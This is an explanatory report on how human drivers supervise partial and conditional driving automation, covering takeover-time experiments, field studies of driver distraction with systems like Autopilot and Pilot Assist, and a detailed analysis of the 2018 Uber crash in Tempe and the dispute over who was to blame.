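With a ten-second budget and firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a driver must start braking within 8.3 seconds at 60 km/h, 7.4 seconds at 95 km/h and 6.4 seconds at 130 km/h to stop in time. The average driver would do so at all three speeds. A driver who took 6.1 seconds would have more than 2 seconds to spare at 60 km/h but only 0.3 seconds at 130 km/h. The slowest driver would be too late at every speed and would depend on the car to slow down or stop by itself.

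In practice a driver may be able to change lane, and the car may already be braking when they take over. But the calculation assumes that the driver brakes firmly at once. A time budget that seems generous in a traffic jam leaves much less margin on a fast motorway.

### Drivers who believed the car was driving itself

Participants in simulator studies know that a simulated crash cannot hurt anyone. To test people in a moving vehicle without relying on an unfinished automated system, some researchers hide a human driver in the car and tell the participant that the car drives itself. They call this the Wizard-of-Oz method.

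Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, used a Volkswagen van with a second set of controls in the back, behind a tinted window. On a German test track, the van followed another vehicle through a staged traffic jam at up to 60 km/h. Participants watched a documentary, read and summarised a text, or played Tetris for about 15 minutes at a time, until they received a request to take over. When the researchers later asked them how they thought the automation worked, nobody had guessed that there was a second driver.

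After the third request, the vehicle in front pulled aside, revealing an inflatable car in the lane. The inflatable car was about 175 metres from where the request had begun, so at 60 km/h the driver had at least ten seconds before reaching it.

Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, reported that five of 38 participants (13 percent) took longer than ten seconds to take over, although each had received individual instruction and practised beforehand. Of the participants the researchers could observe, 46.4 percent behaved poorly after taking over. Some moved their seat back into position or turned off the interior light while already driving, and some steered around an inflatable car without looking at the next lane. Takeover times do not measure these lapses. Shi cautioned that they could matter more at 130 km/h, where drivers have less time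 to correct them.

Participants took over faster after Tetris than after the film or the text. Shi and Bengler had predicted this because they expected drivers to switch more easily from a task that makes mental demands similar to those of driving. Tetris requires quick responses to moving shapes, while a film requires no response. But participants played Tetris on a tablet and used a convertible laptop for the other two tasks, so the devices may explain some of the difference.

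The method also works on public roads. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023), 20 people drove in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area while a hidden driver simulated the automation. The study covered only non-critical takeovers. Researchers can hardly stage a collision in real traffic, so experiments in the most realistic settings tend to involve the least dangerous events.

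### Fatigue and sleep

Having nothing to do is also a risk. Shi and Bengler cite experiments in which people sitting in an automated car became more tired, and more likely to fall asleep, when they had no other activity. An engaging task helped keep them awake. Forbidding every distraction at Level 3 could therefore make drivers drowsy, even though they would no longer have to put down a game before taking over.

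Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because too few researchers had recorded it. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take back control, which gives some indication of the effect of drowsiness, but closing one's eyes for an experiment differs from sleeping.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator built to study people who had slept. The seat reclined to 45 degrees during the automated drive. For a takeover, the seat moved upright while a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds and then continuously, and after 30 seconds the car stopped. Level 3 does not permit the driver to sleep, so the setup is closer to a possible future system than to the cars on sale. The 30-second warning is also three times the ten-second minimum.

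### Short drives and expected events

The automated part of an experiment commonly lasts minutes, while an owner may use a system for years. Participants also know they are in a study and have often just practised taking over. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate the request to take over responded about half a second faster.

A single unexpected event can change how drivers behave for the rest of the session. DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes an experiment in which drivers spent 35 percent of the time looking at the road and the parts of the car needed to control it. This rose to about 44 percent over a ten-minute period after a false alarm, and to 54 percent after an error that the car did not announce. Later takeovers in the same session therefore involve a more watchful driver. Ten minutes is too short to show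 how long that watchfulness would last outside the experiment.

The low stakes could have the opposite effect and make people in a simulator slower, because no real obstacle threatens them. The experiments are therefore better for identifying which conditions slow takeovers than for measuring exactly how many seconds they take on a real road.

### Failures with no warning

A Level 2 driver, or a safety driver such as the one in Tempe, may get no takeover request and have to notice the problem unaided.

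When researchers compared takeovers with and without a request in the same experiment, drivers took over more than half a second faster with the request. Across the experiments collected by Zhang and colleagues, takeovers without a request were slightly faster on average, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75, but the experiments without a request were mostly about Level 2, where participants were already supposed to be watching the road.

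Drivers using automation respond more slowly even when they are watching the road. According to Eriksson's thesis, people driving manually take about a second to respond when the car in front brakes suddenly. Young and Stanton tested drivers whose automation failed just as the car ahead braked. Those using adaptive cruise control took 2.13 seconds to brake, and those who also had automated steering took 2.48 seconds. The second group took about a second and a half longer than manual drivers, and a car at 130 km/h travels more than 50 metres in that time.

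Some drivers do not recover. In an earlier experiment by Stanton and colleagues, more than a third failed to regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed. In a presentation on test-track studies for the European research project L3Pilot, Streubel reported that 28 percent of participants crashed in a study of supervised automation. Everyone who crashed had reacted in some way, but a third of them never put their hands on the wheel and almost half did not steer.

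Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how quickly they reacted or steered in that study. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel still has to realise that the car will not steer around the obstacle.

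## Field observation of drivers using partial automation

Researchers put cameras in cars and record ordinary journeys for weeks or months to measure how often Level 2 drivers look away from the road when nobody is telling them what to do. Takeover experiments cannot measure this, because in them an experimenter distracts the drivers to test how well they recover. Most of the field studies find that drivers look away more when the automation is on. Their findings differ on whether drivers also use their phones more, and on whether drivers who look away miss anything important.

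### How a naturalistic study works

In a naturalistic study, researchers lend participants a car fitted with cameras or install cameras in the participants' own cars. The cameras film the driver, and usually also the road and the dashboard, where an icon shows whether the automation is on. Participants drive much as they normally would. Trained coders later review the video and mark each time the driver looks away from the road, picks up a phone or lets go of the wheel.

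The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sponsored one of the larger studies, the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*. Its 120 participants each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed automated.

Researchers usually compare the same driver with the system on and off, so that they don't mistake differences between careful and careless drivers for effects of the automation. But drivers choose when to switch the system on. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, point out that people tend to use it where driving is easy, and that they might be more likely to pick up a phone there even without the system.

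### Four weeks in a Volvo

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, observed ten volunteers in a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system designed for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

The study came from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) initially reported that experienced users were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The researchers later found errors in the video coding, recoded all the Volvo footage and revised the figure to 17. The correction notice describes 17 as the increase since the start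 of the trial, but a later analysis of the same drivers gives it as the comparison with manual driving and puts the increase since the start at about tenfold. The behaviour was still uncommon. In the last two weeks of the trial, these drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of their time with Pilot Assist and 0.6 percent of their time driving manually.

That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two more groups, bringing the total to 29 drivers and about 139 hours of driving on motorway-type roads. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The table gives the share of time that drivers spent on distractions involving the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

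| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original ten) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were more careful than usual when they first used the automation and became less careful once they were familiar with it, which is consistent with complacency growing with experience. Group C, however, was distracted for about a third of the time from the beginning. Volvo had updated the software between the groups, and the researchers had changed the training so that group C heard more about the system's benefits. Group C also drove more than twice as much as either other group. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

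The percentages for groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes, and group A used it for about an hour. Reagan and colleagues compared Pilot Assist with manual driving separately for each group and two-week period. The difference in overall distraction was statistically significant in only two of the six comparisons (group B in weeks 3–4 and group C in weeks 1–2).

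Groups A and B were also distracted in different ways. In the second fortnight with Pilot Assist, group A spent 6.3 percent of the time manipulating a phone. Group B did not do this at all, but spent 24 percent of the time on activities like eating and grooming.

### Long glances

A driver who looks away often but briefly may be safer than one who occasionally looks away for a long time. *The effect of partial automation on driver attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) therefore examined the length of individual glances. Ten people commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week and used Autopilot as much as they were comfortable with. They spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel.

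With Autopilot on, single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time that drivers spent looking away during a cluster of glances. The average total time per cluster did not change, according to the summary by Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. The automation seems to have made drivers more willing to take an occasional very long look away, which may not show up in an average.

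NHTSA's guidelines on distraction treat a task as too distracting if single glances away from the road last more than 2 seconds or the total exceeds 12 seconds. But NHTSA wrote the guidelines for manual driving, so it is unclear whether the same limits suit a car that keeps its own lane and distance.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined where drivers looked around the time they switched Autopilot off, using 290 non-emergency cases. Glances away from the road were longer when Autopilot was on. In a companion paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), the same researchers observed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after the owners switched Autopilot on, glances downwards and at the centre console rose above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving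 increased by 32 percent.

These drivers appear to have treated switching on the automation as permission to look elsewhere. This change was probably too fast to be a vigilance decrement, which would take time to develop.

### One day a week without automation

Cooper and colleagues tried to control for drivers' choice of when to use automation. They lent 30 people in Utah one of five Level 2 models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan for six to eight weeks of commuting, and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. They used painter's tape to cover the part of the monitor that showed whether the system was on, so that the coders wouldn't know.

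Participants texted more and showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually on the same day. But compared with days when they had to drive manually, neither difference was statistically significant. The only clear increase was in listening to the radio. Participants used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, which probably explains the same-day differences.

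Smartphone use rose over the weeks whether or not the automation was on. Some of the apparent growth in complacency may therefore come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car or forgetting the cameras. The Volvo study gives some support to this, since distraction during manual driving also rose in two of its three groups. However, the cars in Cooper and colleagues' study issued more attention warnings as the weeks went on, and some participants treated the warnings as a nuisance they could silence by touching the wheel.

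Cooper and colleagues' design better separates the effect of automation from the effect of easy roads. But 30 commuters are too few to rule out a moderate increase in texting, and people who had agreed to be filmed may have behaved better than usual.

### Combining 41 studies

Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 41 earlier studies with a total of 1,482 participants. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. To compare different measures, Vasta and Biondi divided the difference between automated and manual driving by the spread of the results. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

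| What changed with partial automation | Size of effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 | No |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 | Yes |
| Secondary tasks, all studies | 0.28 | Yes |
| Secondary tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | Yes |
| Secondary tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | No |

The result for gaze is the most reliable. It did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it, though they did find signs of bias in the results for workload and secondary tasks.

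Supervising the car was not clearly less work than driving it, and the result depended partly on how researchers measured workload. Tests of how quickly drivers responded to an extra signal suggested slightly more workload with automation, while drivers' own ratings suggested less, though not quite significantly. Vasta and Biondi propose that drivers bored by supervision may look for other things to do, which brings their workload back to a comfortable level.

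The large effect on secondary tasks comes from only three simulator samples. The weak result on real roads is also inconclusive, because in some of those studies researchers watched the driver or restricted phone use. Averaging over a whole study can also hide a change. Vasta and Biondi record no overall difference in secondary tasks for the 2021 Volvo study, although phone use rose in its second half.

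Experience may explain some of the disagreement. In two studies that compared newcomers with experienced users of automation, only the experienced users did more secondary tasks when the system was on. In another study, Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that the 30 drivers in one sample were more likely to do visual or manual tasks with the automation on, but the 120 drivers in a second sample were not.

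### The MIT study of Tesla drivers

The strongest evidence that drivers remain attentive enough comes from the same MIT research programme as the glance studies. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. Several reviewers watched the footage, identified 8,729 "tricky situations", and discussed each until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They judged that the driver had done so in every case.

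Fridman and colleagues called this functional vigilance. It includes noticing critical signals and deciding sensibly when to drive manually. A driver who read a message on an empty road could therefore still count as vigilant if they looked up and took over before the next difficult junction. This makes the result compatible with the longer glances that Morando and colleagues found.

*MIT Study*, a summary posted by Rei on Slashdot, breaks down the drivers' responses to tricky situations. Drivers acted before the problem arose in 90.6 percent of cases and reacted quickly to it in 4.5 percent, while the remaining 4.9 percent were classed as "other". The study therefore has a lot of evidence on drivers who anticipated a problem, but only about 390 cases in which they had to react to one. Even if drivers reacted late in one of every 200 such cases, a sample of that size would have about a 14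 percent chance of containing no late response.

The sample also starts from moments when Autopilot disengaged, so it leaves out cases where a driver was looking at a phone while the car handled a hazard by itself and Autopilot stayed on.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticizes how the study chose its participants. The researchers recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts and shareholders might want to make Autopilot look safe. They screened the people who borrowed MIT's cars and gave them more training than a normal buyer gets. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, was a long-standing critic of Tesla's safety claims and disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but the objections don't depend on his neutrality. He also noted that the data included no crashes and that the paper had not been peer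 reviewed.

Fridman and colleagues suggested that drivers may have stayed alert because Autopilot made enough mistakes to remind them of its limits. If so, the finding might not hold for a more reliable system. The finding is good evidence that these drivers managed an imperfect system well, but weak evidence about how a typical owner responds to a rare failure without warning.

### What owners say

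Surveys can reach more drivers than cameras can, and can also record what drivers believe about their cars. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems in 2021 for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2023). The table lists activities that respondents reported doing at least sometimes.

| | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot | Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist |
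|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable treating the system as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Texting, system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Texting, system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds, system on | 54% | 44% | 22% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds, system off | 12% | 19% | 10% |

Super Cruise was the only one of the three systems that allowed hands-free driving, and its users were the most likely to treat it as self-driving. The design may encourage this, but the groups surveyed also differed. About 61 percent of Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31 percent of Autopilot users, and most Super Cruise users answered the survey by phone, while most Autopilot users answered online.

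Some of the smaller percentages are hard to believe. Ten percent of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept with the system on, but 6 percent said they slept while driving without it. A few people may have answered carelessly or as a joke. That could hardly explain the difference between 14 and 49 percent in texting among Super Cruise users, though people may misremember how often they text in each mode.

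IIHS later surveyed 1,260 owners to examine how partial automation should respond when the driver adjusts the steering. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while GM's and Tesla's stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* favours keeping the system on.

### Newer systems and the link to crashes

The cars in most of these studies date from 2020 or earlier, and many of their systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Hands-free driving has since become more common. Mixon, a senior manager for BlueCruise at Ford, reported a sharp increase in its use during 2025. Field studies have not kept up with this growth. *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* (2024), for example, covered automatic lane changes with Super Cruise but had only 12 drivers, who each used the car for ten days.

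Field studies also record too few crashes to show whether looking away more causes more of them. Drivers may choose safe moments to look away, and a car that keeps its lane and following distance may protect them while they do. Reagan and colleagues expect the same distraction to be less dangerous with automation, other things being equal, but say nobody has demonstrated this yet.

In the first two weeks, group C was distracted 15.2 percent of the time when driving manually and 31.8 percent of the time with Pilot Assist. If the distractions were otherwise alike, the automation would have to make each distracted second less than half as dangerous to offset the increase.

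## The Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and looked up about a second before the impact.

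Few failures of supervision are as well documented as the Tempe crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the software's log of what it detected, video of the road and video of Vasquez, so investigators could compare what the car and its supervisor were doing at the same moment.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended on the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) and on a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software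 treated it as stationary.

Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the neighbouring lane and stationary |
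| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time, but each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough to provide some history of her movement, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the Volvo. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because she was not at a crosswalk, and it could have predicted that she would cross only by tracking her consistently.

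At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the safety driver time to take over. But the car gave no signal when the delay began, so a safety driver who had not already seen the hazard would not know to act.

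The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to brake hard after a pause only if that would prevent a collision, and it was too late for that. The car instead sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The pause probably mattered less than the software's failures in the four seconds before it. Uber limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared per second. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking the software allowed, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph. That might have improved Herzberg's chances of survival, but the car could have avoided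 hitting her only if the software had recognised earlier that she was crossing.

### Where the safety driver was looking

Vasquez had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console before leaving the garage. She looked down towards that spot for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car then spent moving on public roads, or 34 percent of the time. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel more than 500 metres. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue.

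In the three minutes before impact, the safety driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The final one began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. According to the police, she looked up even later, half a second before impact (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*).

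About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that the automation was disengaging, and the safety driver took control 3 seconds later, close to the average in takeover experiments. She switched the automation back on shortly afterwards. The car gave no further alert until 0.2 seconds before the collision.

Accounts differ on what she was looking at. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. She told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which safety drivers reported unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played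 on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera inside the car recorded her gaze, but the phone in the console was outside its view.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The range comes from two assumptions about when such a driver would have seen her.

The Volvo was about 107 metres away and still leaving a bend when its radar first detected Herzberg. Drivers in a bend look mainly at their own lane, so even a careful one might have missed her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the Volvo had reached the straight and was 74 metres away, and Herzberg had just entered the neighbouring lane, where a driver scanning the road normally should have had her in view.

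Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. From 44 mph, it would take 2.1 seconds to stop. The investigators appear to have subtracted this stopping time from the time before impact:

5.6 s − 2.1 s = 3.5 s

3.9 s − 2.1 s = 1.8 s (the NTSB gives 1.9)

This method is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. The Volvo needed about 21 metres to stop. A driver who saw Herzberg from 74 metres could therefore have travelled another 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, before braking and still stopped in time. From 107 metres, the driver would have had about 4.3 seconds.

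Even an attentive supervisor might have needed most of the 2.7 seconds to respond. In *Death By Uber 3*, Green cites a simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson in which another vehicle approached from the side. People driving manually took about 0.9 seconds to respond, and people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4. A supervisor with that response time who first saw Herzberg at 74 metres would barely have stopped in time, and a slower one would not have. But even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact, and might have given Herzberg time to walk clear. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time "to avoid the crash or mitigate the impact".

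The calculation also assumes that Herzberg was visible. She wore dark clothing, and her bicycle had no reflectors on the side facing the car. Four nights later, the police put an officer in similar clothing on the road with a bicycle, and a second officer driving the Volvo could see the first from 194 metres away. But the driver was going 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, which made the test much easier than the real situation.

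In Uber's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. A driver who could see no more than the video shows would have had almost no time to respond. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. Sheila Polk, an Arizona prosecutor who reviewed the case, also thought the video was probably inaccurate. In a letter returning the case to the local prosecutor, she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen (Polk, 2019).

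### The protections Uber removed

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's automation was on. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

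Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to leave its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

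The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 to 44 mph when the braking would have started, at the upper limit of the speeds for which Volvo designed its pedestrian protection. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is good evidence that the factory system would have helped, though the exact figure of 17 in 20 is less certain.

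Uber had also removed a second person from the car. During early tests, a safety driver sat at the wheel while a colleague recorded events on a laptop. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the driver ideally called out traffic signs, cyclists and other obstacles, and the colleague confirmed that the software had detected them. This routine gave the driver a reason to keep watching the road, and the colleague would notice if the driver looked away.

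In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording events easier, and that using one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Wired reported that some employees had heard the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denied that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the safety drivers, said that a person working alone would normally test only more mature versions of the software.

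Managers could have used the cameras inside the cars to see which drivers were looking away from the road, but they rarely watched the footage. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. A supervisor told Wired that the company did not check drivers in real time because it did not want them to feel spied on. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award, so nothing in her file would have prompted a check.

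On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some safety drivers seemed poorly trained. Miller asked Uber to put a second person back in each car and argued that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely.

Each of these decisions had a practical reason, but together they left Vasquez as the main protection against software errors. Uber also knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers to expect them, and drivers told investigators that they met such people routinely. Yet the software could not treat a pedestrian as intending to cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times.

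### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
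| Uber's software in an emergency | One-second pause, no hard braking just to reduce an impact | No pause, hard braking even if a collision is unavoidable |
| Tracking history | Lost when the classification changed | Kept |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Possible goal of crossing |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
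| Maximum time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |

Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting braking commands. The incompatibility that had justified switching off the emergency braking was therefore fixable, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber knew exactly which situation the new software had to handle, so the result shows that the company had corrected the known faults but is little evidence about any others.

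Before the crash, Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. Afterwards it set up a separate department and hired people with experience of safety management in aviation. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit. It also urged Arizona to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, another company could still legally test in Arizona just as Uber had.

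### The dispute over blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. A test of Herzberg's blood had found a high level of methamphetamine.

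The agency is not supposed to determine fault or legal liability in its investigations. But many readers will take "probable cause" to mean the party mainly to blame, and only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked Polk, the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County, to decide on charges. In a March 2019 letter, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision on other charges. The letter did not explain the legal reasoning.

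Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Vasquez's lawyers argued that the grand jury had indicted her without hearing information critical to the case (Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*).

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a colleague: "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen." The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how visible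 Herzberg was or which phone Vasquez had been looking at.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which an operator takes the blame for a system they only partly control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person closest to a failed automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology.

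The moral crumple zone describes the legal outcome in Tempe well. Vasquez had no say in how the software classified objects, whether the Volvo's emergency braking was on or how many people sat in the car, but she did control where she looked. The concept explains why her share of the blame may have been too large, but it does not show that she was blameless.

Marc Green, who writes about human factors and has worked as an expert witness, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that Vasquez's loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 uneventful laps of the same route. He says she felt comfortable looking away for so long because experience had taught her that nothing much would happen. In his view, Uber was better placed to prevent the death because it had more time, knowledge and resources. Green also suspects that investigators favour the cause closest in time to a crash, and cites a review by Holden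 of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, which attributed 26 to a human.

Experiments offer some support for this view. Green describes a simulator study by Fu and colleagues in which participants supervised a car that was supposed to detect pedestrians. As long as the car occasionally missed a pedestrian, participants stayed alert and avoided collisions. After a series of trials in which the car detected every pedestrian, it missed one, and most participants' cars hit that pedestrian.

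Laboratory studies do not show that everybody stops watching reliable automation, so "inevitable" is too strong. The NTSB counted the earlier laps but did not report how often Vasquez had to intervene, so it is unclear how uneventful they were.

Green treats the Volvo as a Level 3 car that failed to issue a timely takeover request. The NTSB describes the intended design as Level 4, and Uber told safety drivers to watch the road continuously, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Vasquez therefore had no official reason to wait for a request, although the alert she received earlier that evening may have encouraged her to expect one.

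Green's most extreme conclusion is that looking away "had no effect on the outcome", because very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even while watching the road. This depends on Herzberg being very hard to see, and the police test and the investigators' observations are evidence against this. The conclusion also conflicts with Green's statement elsewhere that the chance of avoiding the crash was very low but would have been higher if Vasquez had been watching the road.

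### Complacency or misconduct

The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but it also described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. Both descriptions can be true, because complacency may explain why deliberately breaking a rule felt safe.

The streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached public roads, so a vigilance decrement during the trip cannot explain why the show was playing. Trust built up over earlier laps might explain it. If the driver was watching the show, she chose to start it, and Uber's rules clearly prohibited using a phone while operating a car.

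Adam Caplinger, an Uber safety driver in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing. Uber fired him. Caplinger and another dismissed driver told Wired that they would not have taken their photographs with a second person in the car.

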